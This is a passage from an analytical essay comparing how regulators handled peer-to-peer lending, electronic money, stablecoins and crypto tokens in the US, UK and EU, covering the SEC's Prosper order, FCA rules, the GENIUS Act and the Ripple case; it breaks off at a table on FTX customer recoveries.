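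If Maria stops paying, the lenders lose their money and the platform loses only its future fees. The lenders don't know who she is, so they rely on the platform to pursue her. Spreading money over many loans protects a lender against one bad borrower but not against a recession. Suppose someone puts $10,000 into 400 one-year loans at 12 percent. After fees, the lender still earns about 5 percent if 5 percent of the borrowers default and pay nothing, but loses more than 2 percent if 12 percent do. The lender also depends on the platform staying in business to collect hundreds of small debts.

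### The order against Prosper

Prosper, the first large American platform, began making loans in late 2005 without registering anything with the SEC. It had arranged about $174 million of loans by November 2008, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Prosper Marketplace, Inc* (2008). The SEC concluded that Prosper had been selling unregistered securities to its lenders. Prosper accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

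The SEC first applied the Howey test for investment contracts. Lenders put up money and bore the whole loss if a borrower defaulted. The SEC found a common enterprise because most loans had several lenders, most lenders funded several loans, and everyone depended on the platform. Lenders expected interest, and Prosper did nearly all the work of producing it by listing borrowers, running the auctions that set interest rates at the time, and collecting payments.

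The SEC then applied a second test, which the Supreme Court had set out in *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1990) for notes, meaning written promises to repay. Courts presume that a note is a security unless it closely resembles a kind that is not, such as a home mortgage note or a note for consumer financing. They compare the notes on four points:

- *Motive.* Prosper's lenders wanted a better return than they could get elsewhere. Some also wanted to help people, but the SEC did not think that altruism ruled out a profit motive.
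- *Distribution.* Prosper offered the notes on the internet to the public, with no test of financial knowledge.
- *Public expectations.* Prosper's website compared the notes with stocks, certificates of deposit and money markets, so a reasonable person would have thought of them as investments.
- *Other regulation.* No other body of law protected lenders if a borrower lied about a job or even an identity, or if Prosper itself misled them.

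Maria's promise to repay looks a lot like consumer financing, which is on the list of notes that are not securities. But the SEC had a strong case because Prosper sold pieces of such promises to the public as investments. Under the fourth point, the argument for securities law would have been weaker if Congress had already given lenders a supervisor of their own.

The order covered only Prosper, but *If It's Not Broken, Don't Fix It*, a law article on the SEC's approach, concludes that the same reasoning would apply to Prosper's rival LendingClub. Kiva, a nonprofit platform that funds small loans mostly in developing countries, fell outside securities registration because it pays lenders no interest, even though they can lose everything they put in.

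### What registration cost

LendingClub stopped selling notes in April 2008 and registered by October, lending its own money in the meantime. Prosper stopped in October 2008 and reopened in July 2009. According to NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, Prosper also settled with the states, agreeing to pay a $1 million fine and to stay out of each state until it had registered there.

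Registration was continuous, because each new loan meant new securities. In May 2011 alone, Prosper filed 72 supplements to its prospectus and LendingClub filed 126, some covering notes as small as $25. Staff at the SEC and both companies told the GAO that lenders were unlikely to consult these filings when choosing loans, since the platforms' websites showed the same information. The filings gave lenders a right to sue if the information was false, but they also put borrowers' details in a public database. The GAO checked 275 loan listings and found 47 in which the borrower had given enough information that someone might identify them.

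State law was a bigger obstacle for ordinary lenders. In April 2011, people in 20 states could not lend on either platform. Texas normally required a company selling debt to have enough cash flow to repay it, a test that made little sense for platforms that owed lenders only what borrowers paid. Seven states admitted one or both platforms but set minimum incomes or wealth for lenders and limited their lending to 10 percent of their net worth. The platforms had to ask lenders whether they met these standards but did not have to check their answers.

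Registration also left lenders more exposed if a platform went bankrupt. Before 2008, the platforms transferred the borrowers' promissory notes to the lenders. After registering, they kept those notes and sold lenders notes that the platforms themselves issued, which paid out only if the borrower paid. Lenders had no direct claim on the loans, so their rights in a bankruptcy were uncertain. The SEC required the platforms to disclose this risk, but its staff thought that telling a company how to prepare for bankruptcy was outside the role of securities law.

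Some firms left the market. Loanio, a new competitor, appeared to be halting operations within days of the Prosper order, according to the blog post *Prosper in violation of SEC; Loanio to halt operations* (2008). The British company Zopa had closed a small American venture with credit unions in October 2008, but blamed the worsening credit market. One former executive told the GAO that state securities rules were a key reason for leaving. Prosper and LendingClub had attracted their customers before registering, but later entrants would probably have to register first.

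Registration does not seem to have caused the worst losses. Prosper had accepted borrowers with very low credit scores before October 2008, and lenders' average annual return on all its loans since it opened was about minus 3 percent as of March 2011. On the loans it made after reopening, with a higher minimum score, Prosper reported an average annual return of more than 11 percent, but that figure covered only loans that were at least ten months and less than two years old. Buyers of unregistered securities can sue to get their money back, and in 2013 Prosper agreed to pay $10 million to settle a class action by its early lenders.

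### One regulator or several

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the GAO to study how the government should regulate these loans. The House version of the Act would have exempted the loans from federal securities law and put them under the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Senate version and the final Act left this out. Verstein's *The Misregulation of Person-to-Person Lending* (2011) also proposed moving the loans to the bureau.

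The GAO compared this plan with the existing system, in which the SEC and the states protected lenders while bank and consumer regulators protected borrowers. That system gave lenders the same legal rights as other investors, including the right to sue over false statements. But it was costly, and it let the two companies calculate their advertised returns differently, which made the returns hard to compare. A single regulator could have standardized those figures, examined the platforms, required plans for bankruptcy and balanced lenders' need for information against borrowers' privacy.

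However, the bureau had not yet fully started work, and Congress had designed it to protect consumers, not investors. States could also have kept treating the notes as securities, so the platforms might have moved to a new federal regulator and still faced much of the old burden. Prosper and LendingClub had already spent heavily on registration and worried about the cost of switching. The GAO did not choose between the options, and Congress did not change the system.

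The plan for a single regulator had advantages, but by 2011 it had few strong advocates. The companies that might have pressed for it had already paid to comply with the old rules, and those rules discouraged competitors. Entrenchment usually makes it hard for lawmakers to tighten light rules, but here it helped to preserve heavy ones.

### From individuals to institutions

The GAO noticed in 2011 that a growing number of institutions were lending on the platforms alongside individuals. LendingClub's institutional lenders had invested an average of about $207,000 each, compared with about $8,600 for individuals. Over the next few years both platforms began selling whole loans to institutions in private sales that did not require public registration. LendingClub arranged about $12 billion of loans in 2019, and individuals picking their own notes funded well under a tenth of that. The company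 stopped selling notes to individuals at the end of 2020 and bought a bank early in 2021. Prosper kept selling notes to individuals, but institutions funded most of its loans.

Selling loans to institutions created its own problems. In 2016 LendingClub's chief executive resigned after the company sold $22 million of loans that did not meet the buyer's instructions. But a professional investor can check a loan file and demand that the seller take the loans back, as this one did, while someone with $25 in Maria's loan cannot.

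### A category written for platforms

British platforms did not fit existing law well either. They did not take deposits, and their lenders made loans directly to borrowers instead of buying securities. Until 2014 most platforms had licenses from the Office of Fair Trading, a consumer agency, for activities such as administering debts. The largest platforms formed a trade association in 2011 and asked the government to regulate them, partly because a bad platform could damage the reputation of the others.

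On April 1, 2014, "operating an electronic system in relation to lending" became a regulated activity under the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms. The new category generally covered loans in which the lender or the borrower was an individual or a very small partnership. A platform had to give fair information, keep customers' money separate, hold some capital and take reasonable steps to ensure that somebody would keep collecting the loans if it failed. Existing license holders could continue with interim permission while they applied for full authorization.

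Most respondents supported the proposals, according to the FCA (2014). Their main complaint was about the capital requirements, which some thought were too low and many thought were too high. The FCA reduced them for some firms. The final requirement began at 0.2 percent of outstanding loans, and the percentage fell as the total grew, so a platform with £160 million of loans needed £265,000. That might pay for a few months of winding down but was not meant to cover bad loans. Firms with interim permission did not have to meet the capital minimum.

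The FCA also decided not to limit how much people could invest in peer-to-peer loans, although it introduced a 10 percent limit for ordinary investors buying unlisted shares and bonds through crowdfunding websites. Both kinds of investment were risky and hard to sell. A few respondents warned that disclosure alone would not protect vulnerable customers.

Peer-to-peer lending was already growing fast. Consumers lent £480 million through platforms in 2013, about 150 percent more than the year before, according to Private Banker International. From April 2016, savers could also hold these loans in a tax-free account. By 2019, about 275,000 people had more than £5 billion on 68 platforms, according to FCA estimates cited in the law firm RPC's note *FCA announces new rules on peer-to-peer lending* (2019).

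### The business outgrew the definition

The FCA had promised to review its rules in 2016 and published the full results two years later. Its *Loan-based (‘peer-to-peer’) and investment-based crowdfunding platforms* (2018) shows that the typical platform now advertised a target return and chose the loans itself, instead of just introducing lenders to borrowers. Such platforms had an estimated 88 percent of the market. Their lenders usually did not know whom they were lending to, and some probably thought they had something like a savings account.

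In some cases, borrowers paid about 30 percent interest while lenders received less than 3 percent. A platform that keeps the difference has a reason to make riskier loans, because it earns the extra interest and the lenders bear the defaults. The FCA also found platforms that put loans already in default into customers' portfolios without reducing the price, and platforms that might struggle to identify which lender owned which loan. Some ran contingency funds that topped up payments after a default, which could make lenders think they could not lose money. The national compensation scheme for failed financial firms did not cover these loans.

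The FCA noted that losses had been low but that the industry had not yet been through a recession. Some platforms failed before a recession came. Collateral, which turned out to have no valid permission, closed in early 2018. Lendy, which offered up to 12 percent a year on property loans, collapsed in May 2019, less than a year after the FCA gave it full authorization. It had about £160 million of loans outstanding, more than half of them in default, and its lenders waited years for partial repayment. FundingSecure, another platform that lent against property, failed that October.

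In June 2019 the FCA adopted rules it had proposed ten months before Lendy's collapse. From December 9, people new to peer-to-peer lending could put no more than 10 percent of their investable assets into it unless they had taken regulated advice. Platforms had to test whether customers without advice understood the risks, assess borrowers properly, disclose more and make better plans for closing down.

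These duties would plausibly have reduced the harm at Lendy. A 10 percent limit would have stopped new customers from putting most of their savings into its loans, though it would not have saved the loans. Several American states had imposed a similar limit by 2011. The first British rules were at fault, and the FCA corrected them in five years without a new statute.

### Why the big British platforms left

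Funding Circle, which lends to small businesses, stopped taking money from individuals in April 2020, when it began making government-guaranteed pandemic loans that individuals could not fund. It made the change permanent in 2022. RateSetter halved the interest it paid lenders for much of 2020 to support its contingency fund. Metro Bank bought the company that year and its remaining loans in 2021, so the lenders got their capital back. Zopa obtained a banking license in 2020, closed its peer-to-peer business at the end of 2021 and bought out the remaining lenders at face value.

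Zopa said that failures at other platforms had damaged customers' trust and that changing regulation had made the business harder to sustain. Funding loans with deposits was also cheaper, since savers accept a much lower rate on an insured deposit than on an unsecured loan to a stranger. Both Zopa and LendingClub became banks, so American registration costs cannot fully explain why platforms abandoned individual lenders.

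### The two countries compared

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Two main for-profit platforms in 2011 | 68 platforms in 2019 |
| Lending | About $470 million in total by March 2011; about $12 billion at LendingClub in 2019, mostly from institutions | £480 million from consumers in 2013; more than £5 billion of customers' money on platforms by 2019 |
| Losses of individual lenders | Heavy on Prosper's loans from before registration | Low at the three largest platforms, heavy at Lendy and some other property lenders |
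| Retail access | 30 states and the District of Columbia in April 2011 | Nationwide, with a 10 percent limit for most new lenders from December 2019 |
| Later exits | LendingClub closed to individuals in 2020, while Prosper stayed open | Funding Circle, RateSetter and Zopa closed to individuals between 2020 and 2022 |

The British category was better at letting firms in and giving ordinary people access, while American registration probably kept out some bad platforms along with some good ones, though nobody can count either kind. British lenders also had direct contracts with borrowers, which in principle protected them better if a platform failed, but Lendy's customers found that a direct claim on an unfinished building project was worth little.

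The category does not explain all of the difference in size. By March 2011, three years before the category existed, Zopa had arranged about $200 million of loans in Britain, which had a fifth of America's population, so it had arranged more lending per person than Prosper and LendingClub combined. The growth of 2013 also came before the new rules, although firms already knew regulation was coming.

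The losses are even harder to compare. Many of Prosper's bad loans were outstanding when the financial crisis hit, while Lendy failed in a growing economy because of its property loans, which Prosper and LendingClub did not offer. British savers also had more reason to look for higher returns, because the Bank of England's main rate was 0.75 percent in 2019, while the Federal Reserve's was above 2 percent for most of that year. The stricter British rules had been in force for less than four months when the pandemic closed much of the economy, too short a time to tell whether they would have made peer-to-peer lending safer or just smaller.

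## Electronic money and stablecoins: categories written for one product

Britain tightened its new category for peer-to-peer lending after five years. The European Union had earlier loosened its new category for electronic money. It adopted strict rules in 2000, few firms applied for licenses, and in 2009 it replaced the rules with lighter ones. In July 2025 the United States created a category for stablecoins, which are closely related to electronic money. Banks and crypto exchanges were fighting over a gap in that category before it took effect.

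### Electronic money under the 2000 directive

Electronic money, or e-money, is prepaid value that businesses other than the issuer accept as payment. Suppose Anna loads €50 onto a prepaid card and spends it in shops that have no connection with the card company. The company holds her €50 until the shops claim it. The company owes this money much as a bank owes its depositors, but it does not lend the money out, so most banking law would be excessive for it.

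In the 1990s European banks were promoting chip cards that they hoped would replace coins, and lawmakers wanted other companies to compete with them. European Union lawmakers intended Directive 2000/46/EC to be "technology-neutral" and to avoid hampering innovation. It created the electronic money institution, a licensed firm that could operate throughout the EU under its home country's supervision. Such a firm had four main duties:

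- It needed capital of at least €1 million, or 2 percent of its outstanding e-money if that was more.
- It had to keep customers' money in safe assets that it could sell quickly.
- It had to redeem e-money at face value on request.
- It could do little besides issuing e-money and providing closely related services, and it could not lend.

The capital minimum was hardest on small firms. An issuer with €10 million of e-money outstanding needed €1 million of capital, or 10 percent of that amount, while one with €100 million outstanding needed 2 percent. Governments could waive most of the rules for issuers with up to about €5 million outstanding, but those firms could not rely on their status to operate in other EU countries.

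### Few licenses

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, began the review required by the directive in January 2005. In July 2006 its staff concluded that some of the directive's provisions seemed to have held the market back, according to the Commission's later impact assessment. By 2008 the EU had only about 20 fully licensed e-money institutions and 127 firms operating under waivers. They had issued about €1 billion of e-money, while people held more than €600 billion in cash. In most member states people still did not see e-money as a credible substitute for cash, according to Parltrack, a site that tracks EU legislation.

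Firms complained about the capital minimum and the limits on other business, but they also could not tell whom the directive covered. Almost everyone interviewed for the evaluation wanted this clarified urgently, according to the extract in Money and Payments' *Report on evaluation of the e-money directive* (2006). Mobile phone companies were the most contentious case. A customer with €20 of prepaid phone credit might spend €2 of it on a ringtone from another company. Read literally, the directive made the phone company an issuer of e-money, and an e-money institution could not run a phone network. In practice, almost all member states exempted phone companies, but for different reasons.

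Governments also applied the waivers unevenly. A survey by CEBS, the committee of European banking supervisors, found that some countries had changed the directive's size limits and that five had adopted only some of the waivers. A firm could therefore need a full license in one country but not in another.

### Was it the rules or the market?

The 2009 directive, whose rules applied from April 2011, cut the minimum capital to €350,000 and let issuers run other businesses. It also dropped the requirement that customers' value be stored on an electronic device, which had raised doubts about online accounts. By the early 2020s more than 200 firms had full licenses in the EU, even though Britain, which had licensed a large share of such firms, had left.

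According to a European Parliament summary, the European Commission found that the new rules had largely removed barriers to entry and that interest in licenses and cross-border business had grown. The Commission estimated that compliance cost firms between €25,000 and €500,000, or 1 to 5 percent of their total costs.

But online shopping and smartphones spread during the same years and would have increased demand for e-money under either directive. Banks offer a partial test, because they could already issue e-money under their banking licenses, and their purse cards disappointed too. Belgium's Proton and the Netherlands' Chipknip closed around the end of 2014, since debit cards did the same job. PayPal obtained a British e-money license in 2004 and grew quickly under the strict rules, then became a bank in Luxembourg in 2007. Weak demand for the early products probably explains more of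 the slow start than the capital minimum does.

The 2000 directive's limits on e-money firms' other business may have done more damage. A firm that could sell only e-money had little income besides small fees and the interest on its reserves. Revolut, a British company that started under e-money rules, sold payment cards, currency exchange and many other services through one app, a combination the directive would have made difficult.

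The lighter regime also had drawbacks. Britain's FCA found that payment and e-money firms that became insolvent between early 2018 and mid-2023 were missing an average of 65 percent of the money they owed customers. The 2009 directive already required issuers to keep that money separate or insure it, so the shortfalls were mainly a failure of enforcement. A higher capital minimum would not have covered such losses.

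The EU has since moved to merge even the revised category into general payments law. The Commission was already considering this in 2018, along with an in-between class for "large limited networks" such as big gift-card schemes, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission report on the implementation and impact* (2018). It proposed the merger in 2023, and EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the payments package in November 2025.

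### How a stablecoin works

A stablecoin is e-money in a new form. Suppose a trading firm sends an issuer $1 million. The issuer buys Treasury bills with the money and creates a million tokens on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. The firm can pass the tokens to anyone at any hour without using a bank. When a holder returns tokens, the issuer destroys them and pays a dollar for each. Many issuers redeem directly only for large customers, so most people sell their tokens on an exchange instead. If the exchange price slips to 99 cents, traders can buy tokens and redeem them for a dollar each, which pushes the price back up.

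If the Treasury bills pay 4 percent, the issuer earns $40,000 a year on that $1 million, and the token holders earn nothing.

A stablecoin's safety depends on its reserves. In March 2023 the issuer Circle had $3.3 billion, about 8 percent of its reserves, in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed. Its token, USDC, fell below 90 cents and recovered after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits. TerraUSD had a much weaker design, because holders could exchange it only for a dollar's worth of a sister token, which the system could create without limit. In May 2022 TerraUSD and its sister token collapsed, and holders lost about $40 billion.

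### The GENIUS Act

The U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) covers "payment stablecoins", which are digital payment tokens that the issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of money. Only an approved issuer may create them in the United States, and anyone who knowingly breaks this rule risks a $1 million fine for each violation and five years in prison. The issuer can be a subsidiary of an insured bank or credit union, or a company with federal or state approval. A large public company outside finance, such as a retailer, also needs a unanimous vote of a committee of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

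For every dollar of tokens, the issuer must hold at least a dollar of reserves. These can be cash, bank deposits that it can withdraw on demand, Treasury debt with no more than 93 days to run, overnight loans secured by Treasury debt, or government money market funds that hold only such assets. The issuer generally cannot pledge or reuse its reserves. It must publish their composition every month and have an accounting firm examine the report. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report commits a crime.

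Only a regulator may restrict redemptions at its discretion. That avoids one mistake in the money market fund rules, which let a fund's own board block withdrawals and may have made the 2020 run worse.

Under the Act, regulators must write capital rules, but these may not require more capital than an issuer needs to keep operating. The reserves are supposed to protect holders. They would work well against a rise in interest rates, because short-term Treasury debt loses little value when rates go up, but less well against the failure of a bank that holds a large reserve deposit, which was Circle's problem in 2023. Regulators must therefore also limit how much an issuer keeps at any one bank.

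The Act also amends securities and commodities law so that a payment stablecoin from an approved issuer is neither a security nor a commodity, according to Katten's *Payment stablecoins get smart or GENIUS like*. Congress made a similar exclusion for swaps in 2000, but this time it also gave the product another supervisor. Stablecoins from unapproved issuers do not get the exclusion, which gives companies a reason to seek approval.

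An issuer with up to $10 billion of tokens outstanding can choose state supervision if the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. Once it passes $10 billion, it has 360 days to move to joint federal and state oversight, or it must stop issuing new tokens until the total falls. A federal regulator can waive this requirement. The arrangement lets small firms start under state supervision, but it also gives growing firms a reason to stay just under the limit.

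### Rules still under construction

Congress set a deadline of July 18, 2026, for the final rules. Federal agencies issued at least five proposals in about two months that spring (Kalbaugh and Cohen, *5 Rules In 10 Weeks*, 2026). In June, five agencies proposed customer identity checks (PYMNTS, *Federal Agencies Propose Identity Verification Rule for Stablecoin Issuers*, 2026). The Federal Reserve did not publish proposals for the issuers it supervises until September 24, more than two months after the deadline.

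The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and many of the nonbank issuers, finished its main rule in October. The rule takes effect on January 18, 2027, and leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). Exchanges may keep selling payment stablecoins from unapproved issuers until July 2028.

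One business model already fits the Act awkwardly. The Act assigns a bank's stablecoin subsidiary to its parent bank's regulator. In December 2026 a group of banks asked the Federal Reserve to let them own an issuer together, which would put one company under three federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Ask the Fed to Let Them Share a Stablecoin Issuer* (2026).

### Two classes in Europe

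The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, adopted in 2023, has two classes of stablecoin. An e-money token tracks one official currency, and an asset-referenced token tracks anything else, such as a basket of currencies or gold. The rules for both have applied since June 2024.

| | US payment stablecoin | EU e-money token | EU asset-referenced token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Bank or credit union subsidiary, or a company with federal or state approval | Bank or licensed e-money institution | Bank, or a company with a separate authorization |
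| Reserves | Cash, bank deposits, short-term Treasury debt and similar assets | At least 30 percent in bank deposits (60 percent for the largest issuers), the rest in low-risk liquid assets | Low-risk liquid assets that match what the token tracks, with a similar share in deposits |
| Redemption | At a fixed amount of money | At face value | At the value of the assets it tracks, or by delivery of those assets |
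| Interest | Banned for issuers | Banned for issuers and exchanges | Banned for issuers and exchanges |

European lawmakers reused an existing license for the first class, so Circle could sell its dollar token in the EU after its French subsidiary became an e-money institution in 2024. Tether, the largest issuer, did not seek approval, and big exchanges removed its token for European customers.

They wrote the second class largely because of Libra, a token backed by several currencies that Facebook announced in 2019. By the time the regulation passed, Facebook and its partners had abandoned the project and sold what was left. In the first year of the rules, more than a dozen firms received approval to issue e-money tokens, but none to issue asset-referenced tokens. The unused class may still deter projects like Libra, since it would put strict conditions on them.

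### Interest under another name

The GENIUS Act forbids an issuer to pay holders interest "solely in connection with the holding, use, or retention" of its tokens, but it does not mention exchanges. Circle shares the interest on its reserves with Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange. In 2024, before the Act, Circle paid Coinbase about $900 million out of revenue of $1.7 billion. Coinbase has paid customers rewards of around 4 percent a year on the USDC they keep there. Circle would break the law if it paid customers that money directly.

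An earlier draft from the Senate Banking Committee excluded tokens that paid interest from the definition of a payment stablecoin. An issuer could have left the regime by paying interest, though it might then have been selling a security. According to the Congressional Record, Senator John Hickenlooper proposed extending the final ban to issuers' affiliates and to indirect payments, but the Senate did not adopt his amendment. Many amendments never reach a vote, so this is weak evidence that Congress wanted exchanges to pay rewards, but its members clearly knew about the gap.

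In February 2026 the OCC proposed to presume that an issuer was paying illegal interest if it had certain arrangements with companies that paid holders of its stablecoins. The issuer could try to prove otherwise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes Stablecoin Issuer Regulation, Finalizes Rule on National Trust Banks Authority* (2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to balance the interests of banks and the crypto industry. The final rule dropped the presumption, so the OCC now has to make the case against each arrangement.

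News reports differ on what rewards exchanges may still pay. According to Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026), exchanges cannot pay rewards just for holding or using stablecoins, but the OCC will judge rewards for other activities case by case. One such activity could be supplying tokens to a "liquidity pool" that other people trade from. ABC News' *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards* (2026) reported a broader permission. The American Bankers Association evidently feared the broader reading, as its president said the rule would "preserve the status quo for crypto platforms".

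Banks argue that rewards defeat the purpose of the ban. If stablecoins pay 4 percent and checking accounts pay almost nothing, customers will move their money, and banks will have less to lend. Small banks worry most, because they depend on local deposits. Bankers often cite a 2025 presentation by a Treasury advisory committee that described $6.6 trillion of deposits as at risk, but that figure was the total that could move, not a forecast.

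The exchanges reply that Congress restricted issuers on purpose and that rewards let customers share income that issuers would otherwise keep. Shirzad (2026), in *Bad information about stablecoin rewards is running rampant*, accuses opponents of repeating three claims that others have debunked. Shirzad is Coinbase's policy chief, and the company earns a great deal from the arrangement.

The exchanges interpret the text better, and the banks overstate the effect on total lending. When a customer moves $10,000 from a bank into stablecoins and the issuer buys a Treasury bill, the seller of the bill usually deposits the $10,000 at another bank, so the money stays in the banking system. But it may move from a small-town bank to a large one, and the new deposit may cost the bank more and be withdrawn more quickly, so small banks have a legitimate grievance. The CLARITY Act, a crypto bill stalled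 in the Senate, would let regulators halt rewards if community banks suffered serious deposit losses.

The ban on interest does little to make holders safer. Government money market funds own much the same assets as a GENIUS Act issuer, pass the interest on to investors, and took in money during the 2020 panic. A ban that exists mainly to protect bank deposits encourages people to look for interest elsewhere, just as Regulation Q's limits on deposit interest sent savers to money market funds.

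European lawmakers closed this gap in advance. The 2009 e-money directive barred issuers from paying interest or any other benefit that depended on how long a customer held e-money. The 2023 regulation applied a similar rule to both stablecoin issuers and exchanges, so calling the payment a "reward" does not avoid the ban. This rule is harder to evade, but holders receive no interest.

### When a narrow category helps

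A narrow category works best when it regulates a promise that is unlikely to change. An e-money card from 2000 and a stablecoin from 2026 use very different technology, but both issuers promise to return a customer's money on demand, so rules on reserves and redemption suit both. Stablecoin issuers also got a clear answer on whether they were selling securities, sooner than a court case could have provided one.

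Problems arise when lawmakers also fix the technology or limit the firm's other business. The 2000 directive did both, defining electronic money as value stored on an electronic device and restricting issuers' other activities. The GENIUS Act similarly lists the activities it permits: issuing and redeeming tokens, managing reserves, safekeeping, and work that directly supports these. Unlike the directive, it lets regulators authorize more activities. They can also approve other federal government assets as reserves and tailor capital rules to different kinds of issuer.

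Narrow definitions can also miss the most dangerous version of a product. TerraUSD would probably fall outside the American definition, because its holders were owed another token rather than money. Congress left such tokens to existing law and asked the Treasury to study them.

A scheduled review helps lawmakers correct these mistakes, but it does not ensure that they act quickly. The EU's review began less than three years after member states had to apply the 2000 directive, yet the looser rules arrived six years later, partly because the Commission waited for a broader payments law. The Financial Services Forum and other bank groups asked the OCC to commit to reviewing its stablecoin rules within three years. The OCC expects to update those rules, but it cannot lift the ban on interest because Congress wrote it into the statute. Banks that benefit from the ban will have good reason to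 defend it.

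## Crypto tokens: existing law by enforcement, then attempts at new categories

Congress created a category for stablecoins in 2025 but has not created one for other crypto tokens. From 2017 until early 2025, the SEC dealt with many of these tokens one seller at a time by applying the Howey test, which comes from a Supreme Court case about orange groves. It then dropped most of its pending lawsuits, and in 2026 it announced its own categories. A bill that would have put similar categories into a statute passed the House but stalled in the Senate.

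### How one token can change its legal character

Suppose a start-up wants to build a network on which people rent out spare disk space. It sells 10 million tokens at $1 each and promises to spend the money on writing the software. The tokens have no use yet, and buyers hope the company will succeed and the price will rise, so the sale meets every part of the Howey test. Three years later, the network runs on thousands of computers owned by strangers, customers pay for storage in tokens, and the company has closed. The token itself has not changed, but someone who buys one to store photographs is now in much the same position as someone buying fuel.

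An asset can be sold as part of an investment contract without itself being a security. In Howey, the security was the package of land and service contract, not the land. The SEC and CFTC list later cases in which courts found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and receipts for Scotch whisky, but the animals themselves were not securities. Because people constantly resell tokens to buyers who have never dealt with the company, courts must also decide whether the company's promises pass to those buyers along with the token.

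If the issuer's promises pass to later buyers of a token, any exchange that lists the token is trading securities and has to register with the SEC. If they do not, no federal agency supervises that exchange's trading in the token. The CFTC can sue over fraud and manipulation in direct ("spot") trading of a commodity, but its power to license exchanges mostly covers derivatives.

### The DAO and the lawsuits that followed

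The SEC first set out its position in July 2017, in a report on The DAO, a venture fund that existed as software on the Ethereum blockchain. In spring 2016 The DAO sold tokens for about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's own currency. Token holders were to choose projects to fund by vote and receive a share of the profits. Before they had funded any, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and took about a third of the money. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to alter the blockchain's records to get it back.

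The SEC found that The DAO's tokens met the "efforts of others" part of the test, although the organization supposedly had no managers. The company behind the code had chosen the "curators" who decided which proposals could go to a vote, and the holders were too scattered and poorly informed to control anything. The agency did not sue, but in its announcement the SEC (2017) cautioned that the law could apply to token sales "regardless of the terminology or technology used".

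The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then sued companies that had sold tokens anyway. The messaging company Telegram had raised $1.7 billion in 2018 for a token it had not yet released. In 2020 a judge blocked it from delivering the tokens, and Telegram agreed to return $1.2 billion to investors. Kik, another messaging company, lost its case that year over a sale that had raised about $100 million. LBRY, a small video-sharing network, argued that people really used its tokens to publish and watch videos. It lost in 2022 because it had also encouraged buyers to expect the price to rise, and it later shut down.

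In 2023 the SEC brought a record number of crypto cases, more than 40. It sued the large exchanges Coinbase, Binance and Kraken, arguing that they were running unregistered securities exchanges because some of the tokens they listed were securities.

### Ripple's split result

The payments company Ripple had financed itself for years by selling a token called XRP. The SEC sued in December 2020, and in July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres divided the sales according to who had bought:

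- Ripple had sold about $729 million of XRP under written contracts to hedge funds and other institutions. These were investment contracts, because the buyers knew they were paying Ripple and had heard its plans.
- It had sold about $757 million on exchanges, where buyers could not tell who the seller was. These were not investment contracts. Ripple accounted for less than 1 percent of XRP trading, so most people who bought XRP on an exchange paid a stranger.

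Securities law therefore protected professional investors but not the public, roughly the reverse of what Congress intended in 1933. Within three weeks, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same federal court in New York rejected the distinction in the SEC's case against Terraform Labs, the company behind the failed TerraUSD stablecoin. He wrote that under Howey it makes no difference whether buyers bought on an exchange.

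Rakoff's argument is stronger for a company's own sales. Ripple received the $757 million, and someone who had read its marketing would have expected Ripple to raise the token's price whether they bought directly from the company or on an exchange. Torres's reasoning is more persuasive for resales between strangers, which she was not ruling on.

In 2024 Torres ordered Ripple to pay $125 million, less than the roughly $2 billion the SEC wanted. Both sides appealed. In 2025, under new leadership, the SEC joined Ripple in asking her to reduce the penalty and lift her order against further violations. She refused, and in August both sides dropped their appeals.

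By then the SEC had dropped most of its other large cases. It set up a crypto task force on January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration. In February it ended the Coinbase case, saying it did so to help reform its approach and not because of any view of the merits, and it then dropped the cases against Kraken and Binance. Baker Donelson's *A Potential Turning Point in Crypto Regulation* links the change to the administration's pro-crypto stance. The Ripple and Coinbase cases had been the most likely to produce an appeals court ruling on exchange trading, and both ended without one.

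### Was there a workable way to register?

The SEC's defenders point out that it kept winning in court. Judges with different outlooks ruled for it against Telegram, Kik, LBRY and Terraform, and in March 2024 another let most of its case against Coinbase proceed. Start-ups had raised billions of dollars from the public in 2017 and 2018 with little more than a "whitepaper" describing a plan, and many of the projects were frauds or never produced anything. Securities law exists to make people who raise money this way disclose what they are doing, and the Howey test already covered these sales.

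The industry replied that registration was technically possible but useless in practice. The forms require details of directors, executive pay and company accounts, which reveal little about a network that no company controls. Registration would also have made each token a security in daily use, so a person spending one to store a file might have been making a securities trade. The SEC had never set up a practical way for one exchange to trade registered tokens alongside Bitcoin, which both sides agreed was not a security. Coinbase formally asked for suitable rules in July 2022. The SEC refused in December 2023, and a federal appeals court held in January 2025 that the agency had not adequately explained its refusal.

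The experience of Blockstack, a software company, partly supports both sides. In 2019 it got the SEC's approval to sell tokens to the public under a small-offering exemption, and it raised about $23 million in that sale and a related one abroad. Getting approval reportedly took ten months and about $2 million. In 2021 Blockstack decided that its network no longer depended on the company, though no rule set out how to determine this, and it stopped treating the tokens as securities and stopped filing reports.

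The industry's complaint is therefore weak for a token's first sale but strong for everything afterwards. A company asking the public for $100 million can describe its business and publish accounts. An exchange listing 200 tokens could not have known which of them a judge would call securities, and registering would not have settled the question. Enforcement was also slow. The SEC sued Terraform nine months after TerraUSD collapsed, when holders had already lost their money.

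### What FTX's customers got back

FTX, an exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, stopped paying customers in November 2022 and filed for bankruptcy on November 11. About $8 billion of customers' money was missing, much of it sent to Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also owned. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The group ran several businesses under different rules, which makes it possible to compare how their customers fared.

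| Business | Rules | What customers recovered |
|---|---|---|
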